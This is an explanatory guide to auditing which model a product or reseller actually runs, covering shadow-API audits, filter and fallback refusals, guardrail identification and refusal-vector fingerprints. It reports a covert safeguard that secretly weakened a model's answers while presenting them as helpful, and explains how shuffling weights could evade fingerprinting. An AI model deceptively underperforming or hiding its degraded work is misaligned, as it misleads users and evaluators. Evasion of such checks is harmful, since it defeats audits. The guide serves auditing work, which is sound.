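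An honest reseller will fail the test if OpenAI updates the model behind a name after Oakline has stored its reference answers and the reseller passes on the update. Oakline can avoid this by querying OpenAI's endpoint and the reseller's on the same day. A reseller that stays on the old version will then fail, as it should if the customer expects the new one. The test by Miao and colleagues is sensitive enough to detect the difference between versions, since it could tell apart models within the Claude, DeepSeek and MiMo families.

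That sensitivity also makes false accusations likely. Miao and colleagues tested 26 changes to the settings of endpoints that were still running the advertised model. Some minor changes, including neutral system prompts and shorter output limits, often made the GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models fail, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. When the changes constrained the style or format of the answer, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that Hugging Face's service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model, which was enough to make the MMD test reject it every time. Once they put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

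A failed test is therefore good evidence that the two endpoints behave differently, but weak evidence of fraud. Before accusing the reseller, Oakline should ask whether it adds a system prompt or overrides any settings, then repeat the comparison using the same prompt and settings on the official endpoint.

### Noticing a silent change

The same approach can compare a service's current responses with its earlier ones, which requires no official endpoint. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this might be useful. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

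The method uses prompts for which the model gives almost equal probability to two first words. With randomness set to its minimum, a model nearly always begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word. On a tied prompt, tiny numerical differences between runs determine which word comes first, so both appear over repeated runs. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and then only one word appears. The tester finds five such prompts by trying short random ones three times each, records 50 answers to each, and later collects three more per prompt to check for a change.

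Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger Mistral model. The other seven lack such confirmation, though the researchers suspect a similar swap behind two. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. In laboratory tests on small models, the MMD test needed about 30 times their method's budget for similar accuracy. But a wider search found no tied prompts for about a fifth of endpoints.

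The method can detect a change but can't identify its cause, because a new system prompt or a different graphics chip can break a tie as easily as a new model can. Still, if a service starts refusing more questions while its tied prompts stay tied, the cause is more likely to be a separate filter than new weights.

Some services return log probabilities, the scores a model assigns to possible next words, which make changes to the model much easier to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports using them to detect a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the endpoints the study could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned these scores.

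### The shadow API audit

The largest investigation of false model names concerns shadow APIs, unofficial services that claim to resell access to a named vendor's model. They attract customers in countries that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do not serve, and some undercut official prices. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much academic research depends on these services and whether they deliver what they advertise. Most of the team works at CISPA, a German research centre for information security.

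Zhang and colleagues began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. The code for 92 of these papers called a commercial language model, and 21 of the 92 sent requests to a shadow API. They searched GitHub for other code that used the same API addresses, collected any new addresses they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. They identified 17 services and 187 papers, and peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of the papers. The operators of 15 services did not disclose a verifiable identity, and four services have since shut down.

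For closer testing they chose services A, E and H because these were popular, publicly accessible and offered the right models. They bought access to eight models from each, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, and compared the resulting 24 endpoints with the official ones between September and December 2025.

Some differences were very large. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, while the versions at all three services scored about 37%. Service A's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower than the official one on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Other endpoints were close to the originals. GPT-5-mini did about as well on MedQA at all three services as at OpenAI, and service E's average shortfall on the mathematics and science tests was only 2.64%.

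To test safety, Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests disguised with four known jailbreak techniques and had GPT-4o-mini score how harmful each answer was. With one technique, which scrambles the letters of the request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the three services' versions scored about 0.67. When the requests were encoded, service A's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04, higher than the official model's 0.02. This is the basis for the paper's statement that harmfulness rose to nearly twice the official value. On a set of 100 requests, a gap of 0.02 could come from two harmful answers, so the lower Gemini scores are much stronger evidence of a difference.

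A tester who measures reference refusal rates through a cheap reseller could therefore record the wrong profile under a model's name, and every later comparison using that profile would be affected by the error.

To find out what was running, Zhang and colleagues retrained LLMmap on 60 models and used it on all 24 endpoints. At 11 of them (45.83%) the nearest fingerprint belonged to a model other than the advertised one. Three more (12.5%) matched the right model, but at more than 1.25 times the distance of the official endpoint. These are the 11 mismatches:

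| Advertised model | Service | Nearest fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

In the first four endpoints in the table, a small open model appears to answer under a better-known name, which is the kind of fraud one would expect. In the last four, the matched model has a higher official price than the advertised one. A seller has little reason to supply GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5-mini. LLMmap may have confused closely related models in these cases, or a supplier may have redirected an old name to a newer model.

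The MedQA collapse doesn't fit simple substitution either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the correct fingerprint at all three services. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. The three services agreed with the official answers at nearly the same rate (49.57% to 49.65%), which makes a shared cause likely, perhaps a common supplier or the same setting being lost when requests were passed on.

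### What was answering as "GPT-5"?

Two services that claimed to sell GPT-5 apparently delivered GLM-4-9B, a small open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The evidence that they ran GLM-4-9B is poor, but there is good evidence that their endpoints behaved differently from the official GPT-5. Besides the fingerprints, the MMD test rejected both endpoints on AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

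The mathematics scores are the main problem. On AIME, the two endpoints scored only 2.22 and 7.78 points below the official GPT-5. A model with nine billion parameters should do far worse. To check the substitution they suspected at service H, Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B by itself, and it scored 3.33% on AIME. They don't report doing the same for GLM-4-9B, which was the obvious check. AIME is the hard reasoning test in their study, so the endpoints' scores don't fit their suggestion that a substitute can score about as well as the advertised model on standard tests but fall behind on harder reasoning.

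The fingerprints weren't close matches either. LLMmap measured distances of 20.88 and 23.50 for the two endpoints, compared with 13.14 for the official GPT-5. None of the eight official endpoints was more than 20.01 from its own match. GLM-4-9B was the nearest entry in the database, but there is always a nearest entry, even when none is a good match.

The true model could easily have been missing from that database. Of its 60 entries, 42 came from the original LLMmap and date from 2024 or earlier. Only two were GLM models, both with nine billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues chose the models to test from OpenRouter's usage ranking for November 2025, but the database had no entry for the top two, Grok Code Fast 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, or for GLM 4.6, which ranked eleventh. A larger GLM model would explain both the family resemblance and the good mathematics, though nobody has tested this.

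Services A and E may also have run GPT-5 itself, with a hidden system prompt or less reasoning. In an early measurement on GPQA, they used $5.70 and $5.35 worth of tokens at OpenAI's prices, compared with $14.84 at the official endpoint. Service H used only $7.77 worth, yet its fingerprint matched GPT-5, so low token use is consistent with a cheaper model but doesn't prove one. A and E might also have sent hard questions to GPT-5 and easy ones, like LLMmap's, to a cheaper model.

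Zhang and colleagues checked their methods on six endpoints they had built themselves, three running the advertised model and three running a substitute. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, wrongly flagging 3% of genuine cases and missing 5% of substitutions. The MMD test was right 88.3% of the time and missed 18.7% of substitutions. But all three substitutes, including a GLM-4-9B advertised as GPT-5, were in the database. The check shows that LLMmap recognises GLM-4-9B when that model is in the database, but it did not test what LLMmap reports when the real model is missing from it.

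Zhang and colleagues are careful about some of this. They write that a fingerprint match supports an identification without proving it, and that a mismatch says nothing about the seller's intent. They also acknowledge several other limits:

- The results cover a few months in a market where suppliers change without notice.
- They tested three services and do not extend the findings to the other 14, which may themselves not represent the whole market.
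- Nobody outside the services knows which models were really running.
- The tests cannot show whether a substitute is a quantised, further-trained or distilled model, and a good enough imitation could pass both.

Even so, they use the term "deceptive model claim" for any endpoint whose fingerprint matches a different model. For GPT-5 at services A and E, the evidence supports only the conclusion "not the same as the official endpoint."

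### Proof from cryptography or hardware

All these tests infer the model from its answers, so a careful, dishonest host can work around them. A host could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights. These proofs require a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image-recognition network with 68 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a current language model. That figure is old, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large models as substantial.

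They consider secure hardware more practical. Some recent processors and Nvidia graphics chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. At start-up, the hardware computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if the software does, and signs a report containing it. The software then checks the hash of the model's weights when it loads them. A customer can verify the signature and compare the hashes with the expected ones. Connecting with a key created inside the sealed area prevents the host from diverting the conversation to another model.

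Cai and colleagues measured the cost for Llama-3-8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip:

| Measure | Requests at once | Ordinary | Sealed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

The last row matters most to a commercial host, which serves many customers at once and charges by the token. A 3% loss is small, but the test used a small model on one chip. A model spread over many chips might lose more.

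The larger obstacle is that the host has to cooperate by using the right hardware and publishing its serving software, so that customers know which hash to expect. Customers must also trust the chip maker instead of the host. If the model is open, anyone can compute the hash of the published weights and check that the host is using them. Customers of a closed model have no published file to compare, so the hash shows only that the weights behind a name have stayed the same. A company that resells GPT-6 Sol doesn't hold the weights, so it could prove at most that its own software passes each of Oakline's requests to OpenAI unchanged.

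## Telling the model's refusals from those of filters and substitute models

A dishonest reseller hides its substitutions, but even an honest vendor may answer some questions with a different model, and refusal tests tend to rely on those same questions. For example, questions about viruses, toxic chemicals or computer break-ins help testers tell vendors apart, but vendors' filters often block them or send them to a less capable model. A tester may therefore be counting a filter's refusals or reading another model's answers.

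*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions when it tested Claude Fable 5. A refusal profile built from those questions would describe Anthropic's classifiers and reveal almost nothing about the model behind them.

### What providers return when a filter objects

A tester who can see raw responses can often tell which layer produced a refusal. OpenAI's response format, for example, has a separate "refusal" item for text in which the model declines, and it lists "content_filter" as one of the reasons an answer may be incomplete.

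Anthropic's format is less clear because the stop reason "refusal" can mark either the model's own refusal or a classifier block, according to Anthropic's billing guide for Fable 5. The guide says the category shows which classifier fired, so a category is good evidence of a classifier. A missing category doesn't show whether the model or a classifier refused, because Anthropic also leaves that field empty when a refusal fits none of its named areas.

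Other services use other codes. The table lists the two formats above alongside Microsoft's and those given in Google's *Safety settings* for the Gemini API, Google's *Safety and content filters* for Google Cloud, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Error 400 is the general web code for a bad request.

| Service | Filter blocks the question | Filter blocks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Successful response, stop reason "refusal" | The same, sometimes after partial text |
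| OpenAI's API | Error code such as "cyber_policy" | "content_filter", or a delay and then no text |
| Microsoft's Azure | Error 400 | Finish reason "content_filter" |
| Google's Gemini API | Error 400 with "safety", "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" or "blocklist" | Error 400 with "safety" |
| Google Cloud | A "blockReason" field | Finish reason such as "SAFETY" or "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Successful response, stop reason "refusal" | The same, sometimes after partial text |

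These codes identify the service more reliably than the model. The same Gemini model can produce different codes on Google's two services, and intermediary software can rename them. For example, Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, records Claude's classifier refusals as "content_filter", so someone reading only that log could easily mistake Claude for an OpenAI model.

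An error code may also result from the account's earlier activity rather than the current question. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that for most customers, "cyber_policy" means OpenAI has temporarily withdrawn access after too much suspicious activity. While access is withdrawn, harmless questions fail too. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the code can also apply to a single request.

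Filters also make mistakes. In *Azure OpenAI API*, Microsoft customer dw-eastwind (2026) reported an error 400 on a routine query about buying industrial safety equipment, and a question about varnish fumes could plausibly trigger the same error. By contrast, the Gemini API's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later. If a product built on these models keeps the defaults, a refusal more probably comes from the model or from one of Google's fixed filters.

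People using a vendor's own app see a stock message instead of a code. OpenAI's messages include "This content can't be shown" and "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk". OpenAI lists the first along with older wordings that some app versions still display, and uses the second in an example. A product built on the API doesn't have to show either message.

### What Anthropic hid in Fable 5

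Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it had set the classifiers to catch most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones.

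Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page account of the model's tests and safeguards, originally described a fourth safeguard that worked differently. It covered help with developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, quotes the original. Fable 5 would not switch to another model, and the user would not see that anything had happened. Anthropic would instead make the answers less effective, using methods such as these:

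- changing the prompt before the model read it
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the original text, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also wrote that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". So Anthropic disclosed that the safeguard existed but hid each use of it.

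Press accounts disagree about how Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard worked. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) agrees with the original system card that a user could get a deliberately weakened answer without knowing. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose the restriction. The system card contradicts both of Engadget's claims. Engadget may have confused the hidden safeguard with the visible fallback. The launch post also did not list this fourth safeguard, so a reader could easily think Anthropic had never mentioned it.

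Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests of this kind would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, or return a reason for the refusal through the API. The system card's changelog dates the change to June 11.

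Counting refusals could not have revealed the original safeguard, because Fable 5 still answered. A fingerprint would probably also have matched Fable 5, and that match would have been correct if Anthropic had only changed the prompt. To detect the safeguard, a tester would have needed an unrestricted copy of the model and a way to compare the quality of the answers, and the public had no such copy.

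### Benchmark scores from two models

Even the visible fallback caused trouble for professional evaluators. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done a task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, safeguards affected about 35% of tasks, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 finished alone and 17.6% on those diverted to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

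Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and published a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included Opus 4.8's fallback answers and one that counted refusals as failures. The two scores were almost equal on its overall index (75.14% and 74.92%), but were 93.18% and 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher GPQA Diamond score, which was listed under Fable 5's name.

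The same thing can happen to a fingerprint. If a tester had used science questions to record reference answers for Fable 5, a large share of those answers could have come from Opus 4.8. With cooking questions, nearly all of them would have come from Fable 5.

### Where flagged requests go now

The routes have changed since June. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 send requests about biology, chemistry and frontier model development to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are refused without a switch to another model. In Anthropic's apps, questions about poetry, viruses and malware could therefore get answers from three different models. The app labels each answer, and after a switch it stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes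 it back.

When a developer has turned on fallback in the API, one fallback can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. This can mislead a tester because those answers lack the usual marker for a switch, although the field naming the model is still correct. Anthropic recognises the conversation by a hash of its opening content, so an identical question in a new chat might also go straight to the substitute, and varying the wording is a sensible precaution.

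If the substitute model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal instead. The same question could then get an answer at night and a refusal at noon, even though no model had changed. When a classifier stops an answer that is already streaming, the substitute continues from the partial text, so one reply can contain text from two models.

If a product displays token counts, they could reveal a switch to a substitute model even when the product hides the model's name. In Anthropic's sample response, the same request takes 535 input tokens on Fable 5 and 412 on Opus 4.8. The sample is only an illustration, but one would expect a difference of about 30% if the two models use different tokenizers.

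OpenAI relies more on delaying responses. For some GPT-5.6 models, an automated check could hold up a cybersecurity or biology request, then release or withhold the answer. The user could choose to retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, and OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user. A later version of OpenAI's article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* still describes the delays but no longer mentions the retry.

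In 2025, some ChatGPT users got a different model without choosing one. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, on a test that sent individual messages about sensitive or emotional topics to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. ChatGPT named the active model if asked, and The Decoder reports that users identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". This routing was part of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about products built on OpenAI's API, and it predates the current models.

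A tester's own probes can also change how OpenAI's service behaves. With GPT-5.6, many risky requests from one account could lead to checks on every request, even harmless ones. For products built on the API, OpenAI can block a single end user if the product maker sends a separate identifier for each person. Without identifiers, repeated high-risk requests can lead OpenAI to cut off the whole company. A careless tester could shut down Oakline's assistant for all its customers, so it is safer to ask only a few sensitive questions and keep them mild.

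### Identifying the filter from its refusals

If filters cause many of the refusals, a tester might try to identify the filter itself. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with AP-Test in *Peering Behind the Shield*. For each candidate guardrail, they prepared prompts that that guardrail would flag as unsafe but other guardrails and ordinary models would accept. They then measured how often a product refused those prompts.

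Let $r_t$ be the share of prompts that the candidate guardrail flags when the tester runs it directly, and $r$ the share that the product refuses. In the experiments, the match score was

$$\text{MS} = \left(\frac{\min(r, r_t)}{r_t}\right)^2$$

and a score above 0.5 counted as a match. Suppose a guardrail flags 90% of its prompts. A product that refuses 70% of them scores (0.7/0.9)², or about 0.60, and matches. One that refuses 60% scores 0.44 and doesn't. In general, the product has to refuse at a little over 70% of the guardrail's own rate.

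Yang and colleagues tested four candidates: WildGuard and three versions of Meta's LlamaGuard. They built 11 test agents on Llama 3.1 and another 11 on GPT-4o. In each set, one agent had no guardrail and the other ten each had a different one. When the guardrails checked the input, all 88 verdicts were correct. The gaps in score were often wide. On WildGuard's prompts, for example, the Llama 3.1 agent with WildGuard scored 1.00 and no other Llama 3.1 agent scored above 0.05.

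Changing the underlying model hardly affected these scores, so the refusal rates identified the filter but gave almost no evidence of whether the model behind it was Llama or GPT-4o.

AP-Test was also always correct on output filters and on 36 Llama agents that combined different input and output filters. The margins were smaller for output filters, where one wrong candidate scored 0.44. Two guardrails that other developers made by further training LlamaGuard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on LlamaGuard's prompts. Yang and colleagues count these as correct because they were looking for a guardrail or its derivatives, but a match may therefore identify only a family of guardrails.

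The perfect scores were for open guardrails that are themselves language models. Yang and colleagues did not test keyword lists or fully proprietary filters, so AP-Test could not have named Anthropic's classifiers. The formula's score also never falls when a product refuses more, so a product that refuses everything scores 1 for every candidate. Their agents did not expose this weakness, but Oakline's assistant, which declines anything that isn't about furniture, would seem to be running all four guardrails.

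### Separating the layers

Harmless control questions fix that problem, and they are the starting point for working out which layer refused. A tester can proceed in this order:

1. Write pairs of questions on the same subject, one harmless and one mildly sensitive, both within what the product is for. For Oakline, one pair might ask about putting wax over old varnish and about using bleach after paint stripper. If the assistant refuses both, the cause is probably a rule about topics or a fault.
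2. Ask each question in several wordings, each time in a new chat. A stored message stays exactly the same, while a model usually fits its refusal to the question. Since a system prompt can also tell the model to use a fixed sentence, repeat a few questions in another language. A model will often translate the sentence, but a stored message usually stays as it is.
3. Time the first word of each reply, alternating harmless and sensitive questions so that a busy server affects both equally. A refusal that arrives much faster than a normal answer suggests an input filter. An unusually slow reply suggests an extra check or a second model, since the wait for a substitute Claude model includes the attempt that the classifier declined. If the app shows only finished replies, compare replies of similar length.
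4. Read the stop reasons, model names and token counts, if the product reveals them.
5. Compare the style of the answers to sensitive questions with the style of the answers to harmless ones. The programs that identify models from ordinary text can do this. A consistent difference suggests a substitute, while a slow answer in the usual style suggests that the same model answered after a check.
6. Count refusals last, using only replies that the main model probably wrote, and compare them with each candidate's refusals of the same questions.

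Timing is the weakest of these signs because caching can make a reply fast and long reasoning can make it slow.

### An invented case

Suppose a tester has only Oakline's chat window and two candidate models, A and B. The tester writes ten pairs of questions about furniture care and asks each question in five wordings, twice each. That makes 100 harmless and 100 sensitive requests:

| Reply | Harmless | Sensitive | Typical wait for first word |
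|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at normal speed | 98 | 28 | 1.1 seconds |
| Slow answer | 0 | 12 | 2.6 seconds |
| Refusal in varying words | 2 | 5 | 1.1 seconds |
| "Please call our care team about this." | 0 | 55 | 0.3 seconds |

The assistant refused 60 of the 100 sensitive requests. In earlier measurements without filters, A refused 15% of these requests and B refused 60%, so B looks like an exact match. The likelihood ratio from the section on scoring gives odds of about 10²³ to 1 for B.

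But 55 of the 60 refusals are the same sentence, and it appears sooner than the model normally starts writing. It's also in English even when the tester asks in German. The sentence almost certainly comes from a filter or from Oakline's application, so it shouldn't count as evidence for or against either model.

The 12 slow answers all concern fumes. The tester compares their style with reference answers from several models. Nearly all the harmless answers resemble A's, but ten of the slow ones are closer to those of a third model, C. Another model probably handles questions about fumes, but 12 answers on one subject are not enough to confidently identify it as C.

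That leaves 33 replies to sensitive questions that the main model probably wrote, of which 5 are refusals. The filter is likely to have removed the most alarming questions, so the tester can't use the old rates of 15% and 60%. On the requests that got through, A refuses 12% and B 48%. The odds are now

$$\left(\frac{0.12}{0.48}\right)^{5}\left(\frac{0.88}{0.52}\right)^{28} \approx 2{,}400$$

to 1 for A. If the slow answers came from the main model after all, they would be 12 more non-refusals and would favour A even more strongly. Repeats of the same question aren't fully independent, so 2,400 overstates the evidence, and a model outside the list could fit better than A.

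If Oakline shared a few raw responses, the tester could check the conclusions that rest on timing. An error code in the raw response for the fixed sentence would confirm that a filter produced it. A different model name in one of the slow answers would identify the substitute model, unless intermediate software had rewritten the name.

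## Telling a model from its descendants and imitators

Suppose a tester has set aside the filter's messages and the substitute's answers, and the remaining refusals still look like model A's. Oakline's assistant may run A itself. It could also run a derivative of A, perhaps one that another company trained further on furniture manuals, or an imitator, a model with its own weights whose developer trained it on A's answers until it declined requests the way A does.

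Claude's weights are not public, so a product that refuses like Claude either gets its answers from Claude or imitates it, unless somebody stole the weights or Anthropic hosts a specially trained version. A product that refuses like an open model such as Llama, Qwen or Kimi could be using the original model, a descendant or an imitator. Cursor's Composer 2 is an example of a descendant in a well-known product.

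### Evidence that separates the three

| Evidence | Product runs A | Product runs a derivative | Product runs an imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | A's | Nearly always A's | Usually its own |
| Two-sample test against A, same settings | Usually passes | Usually fails | Fails |
| Refusals on subjects outside the extra training | A's | Mostly A's | Its own |
| A's vendor updates its endpoint | Often changes the same day | No change | No change |
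| Weights | Identical | Related | Unrelated |

A tester without the weights can best rule out an imitator by checking the tokenizer. This doesn't distinguish a model from its derivatives, and programs that analyze whole answers don't do so reliably. LLMmap's most frequent confusion was between a Llama model and a retrained version of it. A two-sample test can do better, but only if the tester can give both models the same system prompt.

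Using the row about subjects requires some knowledge of what the developer copied. Suppose a Chinese company trains its model on Claude's coding answers. The model may explain a bug much as Claude would, but refuse to help organise a petition in Beijing while helping with one in an invented town, because the company's own training covers politics. If the product were sending every request to Claude, its answers about both coding and politics should look like Claude's.

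The categories can also overlap. For example, according to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models that had started out as Qwen and Llama. A tester who examined one of the Llama-based models might find Llama's tokenizer and R1's way of reasoning, and both findings would be correct.

### How to compute a refusal vector

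Someone who has the weights of both models can compare their internal activations. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Zhenyu Xu and Victor Sheng do this with refusal vectors. A refusal vector is the direction in which a model's activations move when it reads a harmful request instead of a harmless one.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token. The length of the list is the model's width, which is 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. Let $z_\ell(p)$ be the list at layer $\ell$ for the last token of prompt $p$. Xu and Sheng use a set $H$ of about 5,000 harmful prompts and a set $S$ of about 5,000 harmless ones, and average the lists for each set:

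$$\mu_\ell^{H} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} z_\ell(h), \qquad \mu_\ell^{S} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} z_\ell(s)$$

They subtract one average from the other and divide by the length of the result, which leaves a direction of length 1:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{H} - \mu_\ell^{S}}{\lVert \mu_\ell^{H} - \mu_\ell^{S} \rVert}$$

They then average these directions over the set $L$ of middle layers, leaving out the first and last few per cent, and rescale to length 1 again:

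$$f = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} r_\ell, \qquad \hat{f} = \frac{f}{\lVert f \rVert}$$

To compare a suspect model $q$ with a candidate $c$, they multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. Because both have length 1, this gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(q, c) = \hat{f}_q \cdot \hat{f}_c$$

For example, in a model with one layer and a width of two, if the harmful prompts average (5, 1) and the harmless ones (2, −3), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the refusal vector (0.6, 0.8). If another model's vector is (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The method doesn't need all 10,000 prompts, since a vector computed from 500 had a similarity above 0.98 with the one computed from all of them.

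### What survives further training

Xu and Sheng tested 76 altered models, all popular downloads from Hugging Face, and matched every one to the right family out of six. The 76 were quantised copies, fine-tuned models (models trained further on new examples), models with adapters (small sets of added weights), and merges. Separately, they measured similarities for a wider range of changes:

| Change | Similarity | Compared with |
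|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.97 to 0.99 | The original |
| Adapter added | 0.80 to 0.96 | The original |
| Fine-tuned | 0.68 to 0.93 | The original |
| Merged with another model | 0.67 to 0.79 | The original |
| Safety training broken | 0.47 and 0.50 | The original |
| Retrained on R1's outputs | 0.53 to 0.63, but 0.33 with the pruned model | Other altered copies |
| Pruned (many weights deleted) | 0.29 to 0.34 | Other altered copies |
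| No shared origin | −0.02 to 0.03 | Each other |

The figures for the pruned model and the one trained on R1's outputs aren't comparable with the rows above them, because Xu and Sheng compared these two only with other altered copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One of those copies was a quantised version, which is almost the same as the original, so its similarity to each model is a reasonable stand-in for the original's. That similarity is 0.57 for the model trained on R1's outputs and about 0.30 for the pruned one. None of the 76 models had been altered in either of these ways, so the perfect score doesn't cover such cases.

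The names of the two models with broken safety training show that other developers made them from Llama 3 8B, but the paper's list of original models has only Llama 3.1. If Xu and Sheng compared them with 3.1, part of the drop to about 0.5 may come from the difference between the two Llama versions. The paper's text also puts the similarity after fine-tuning above 0.9, but in its tables, fine-tuned versions of both Llama models scored about 0.7.

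A high similarity is still very strong evidence of shared weights. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. Even the pruned model's similarity of 0.30 is about 19 standard deviations from zero, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

### Is it a behavioural fingerprint?

Xu and Sheng's method only weakly supports the title's claim of a fingerprint of behaviour, because they compute the vector without looking at any refusals. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the vector reflects every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including subject and phrasing. The results from models with broken safety training support this reading. If the vector measured only the tendency to refuse, removing that tendency should have left little similarity,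 but about half remained.

The near-zero similarities between unrelated models don't show that those models refuse differently, either. When two developers train networks separately, the internal coordinates have nothing to do with each other: the 17th number in one model's list has no connection with the 17th number in the other's. Any two directions taken from such networks should look random relative to each other. The average absolute cosine between random directions is

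$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

or about 0.012 for 4,096 dimensions. Across the 28 pairs of separately trained models in the paper, the average is also about 0.012 (the text says it is below 0.01). Two models that declined exactly the same requests in exactly the same words would probably score just as low, provided their developers had trained them separately.

A developer could hide a copied model from this comparison without retraining it, by shuffling the order of the 4,096 numbers throughout the network and rearranging all the weights to match. The shuffled copy would give the same answers as before, apart from tiny rounding differences, and refuse the same requests, but its refusal vector would have almost no similarity to the original's. The comparison would therefore miss the copy unless the investigator undid the shuffle. Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they did not test attacks aimed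 at their method.

Refusal vectors are therefore better described as a test of shared weights. This makes them more useful for separating derivatives from imitators, because an imitator with its own weights should score near zero however closely its refusals match its teacher's. But nobody has confirmed this with the method, since the only "distilled" model in the paper started from Llama's weights. Its score of 0.57 measures how much of Llama remained after training on R1's outputs. Xu and Sheng would have had to compare the model with R1, a much wider network, to measure how much it acquired from R1.

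The formula multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so it can't compare models of different widths, whose lists have different lengths. Xu and Sheng nevertheless report similarities between Qwen2.5 7B, which is 3,584 wide according to Qwen's published configuration, and seven other models, most of them 4,096 wide. They may have cut or padded the lists, but they don't explain how they handled the mismatch. Width also matters for the perfect score on the 76 models. The seven original models have five different widths, so an investigator could have sorted many of the altered copies into the right family by looking up their widths in a configuration file.

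### The version without weights

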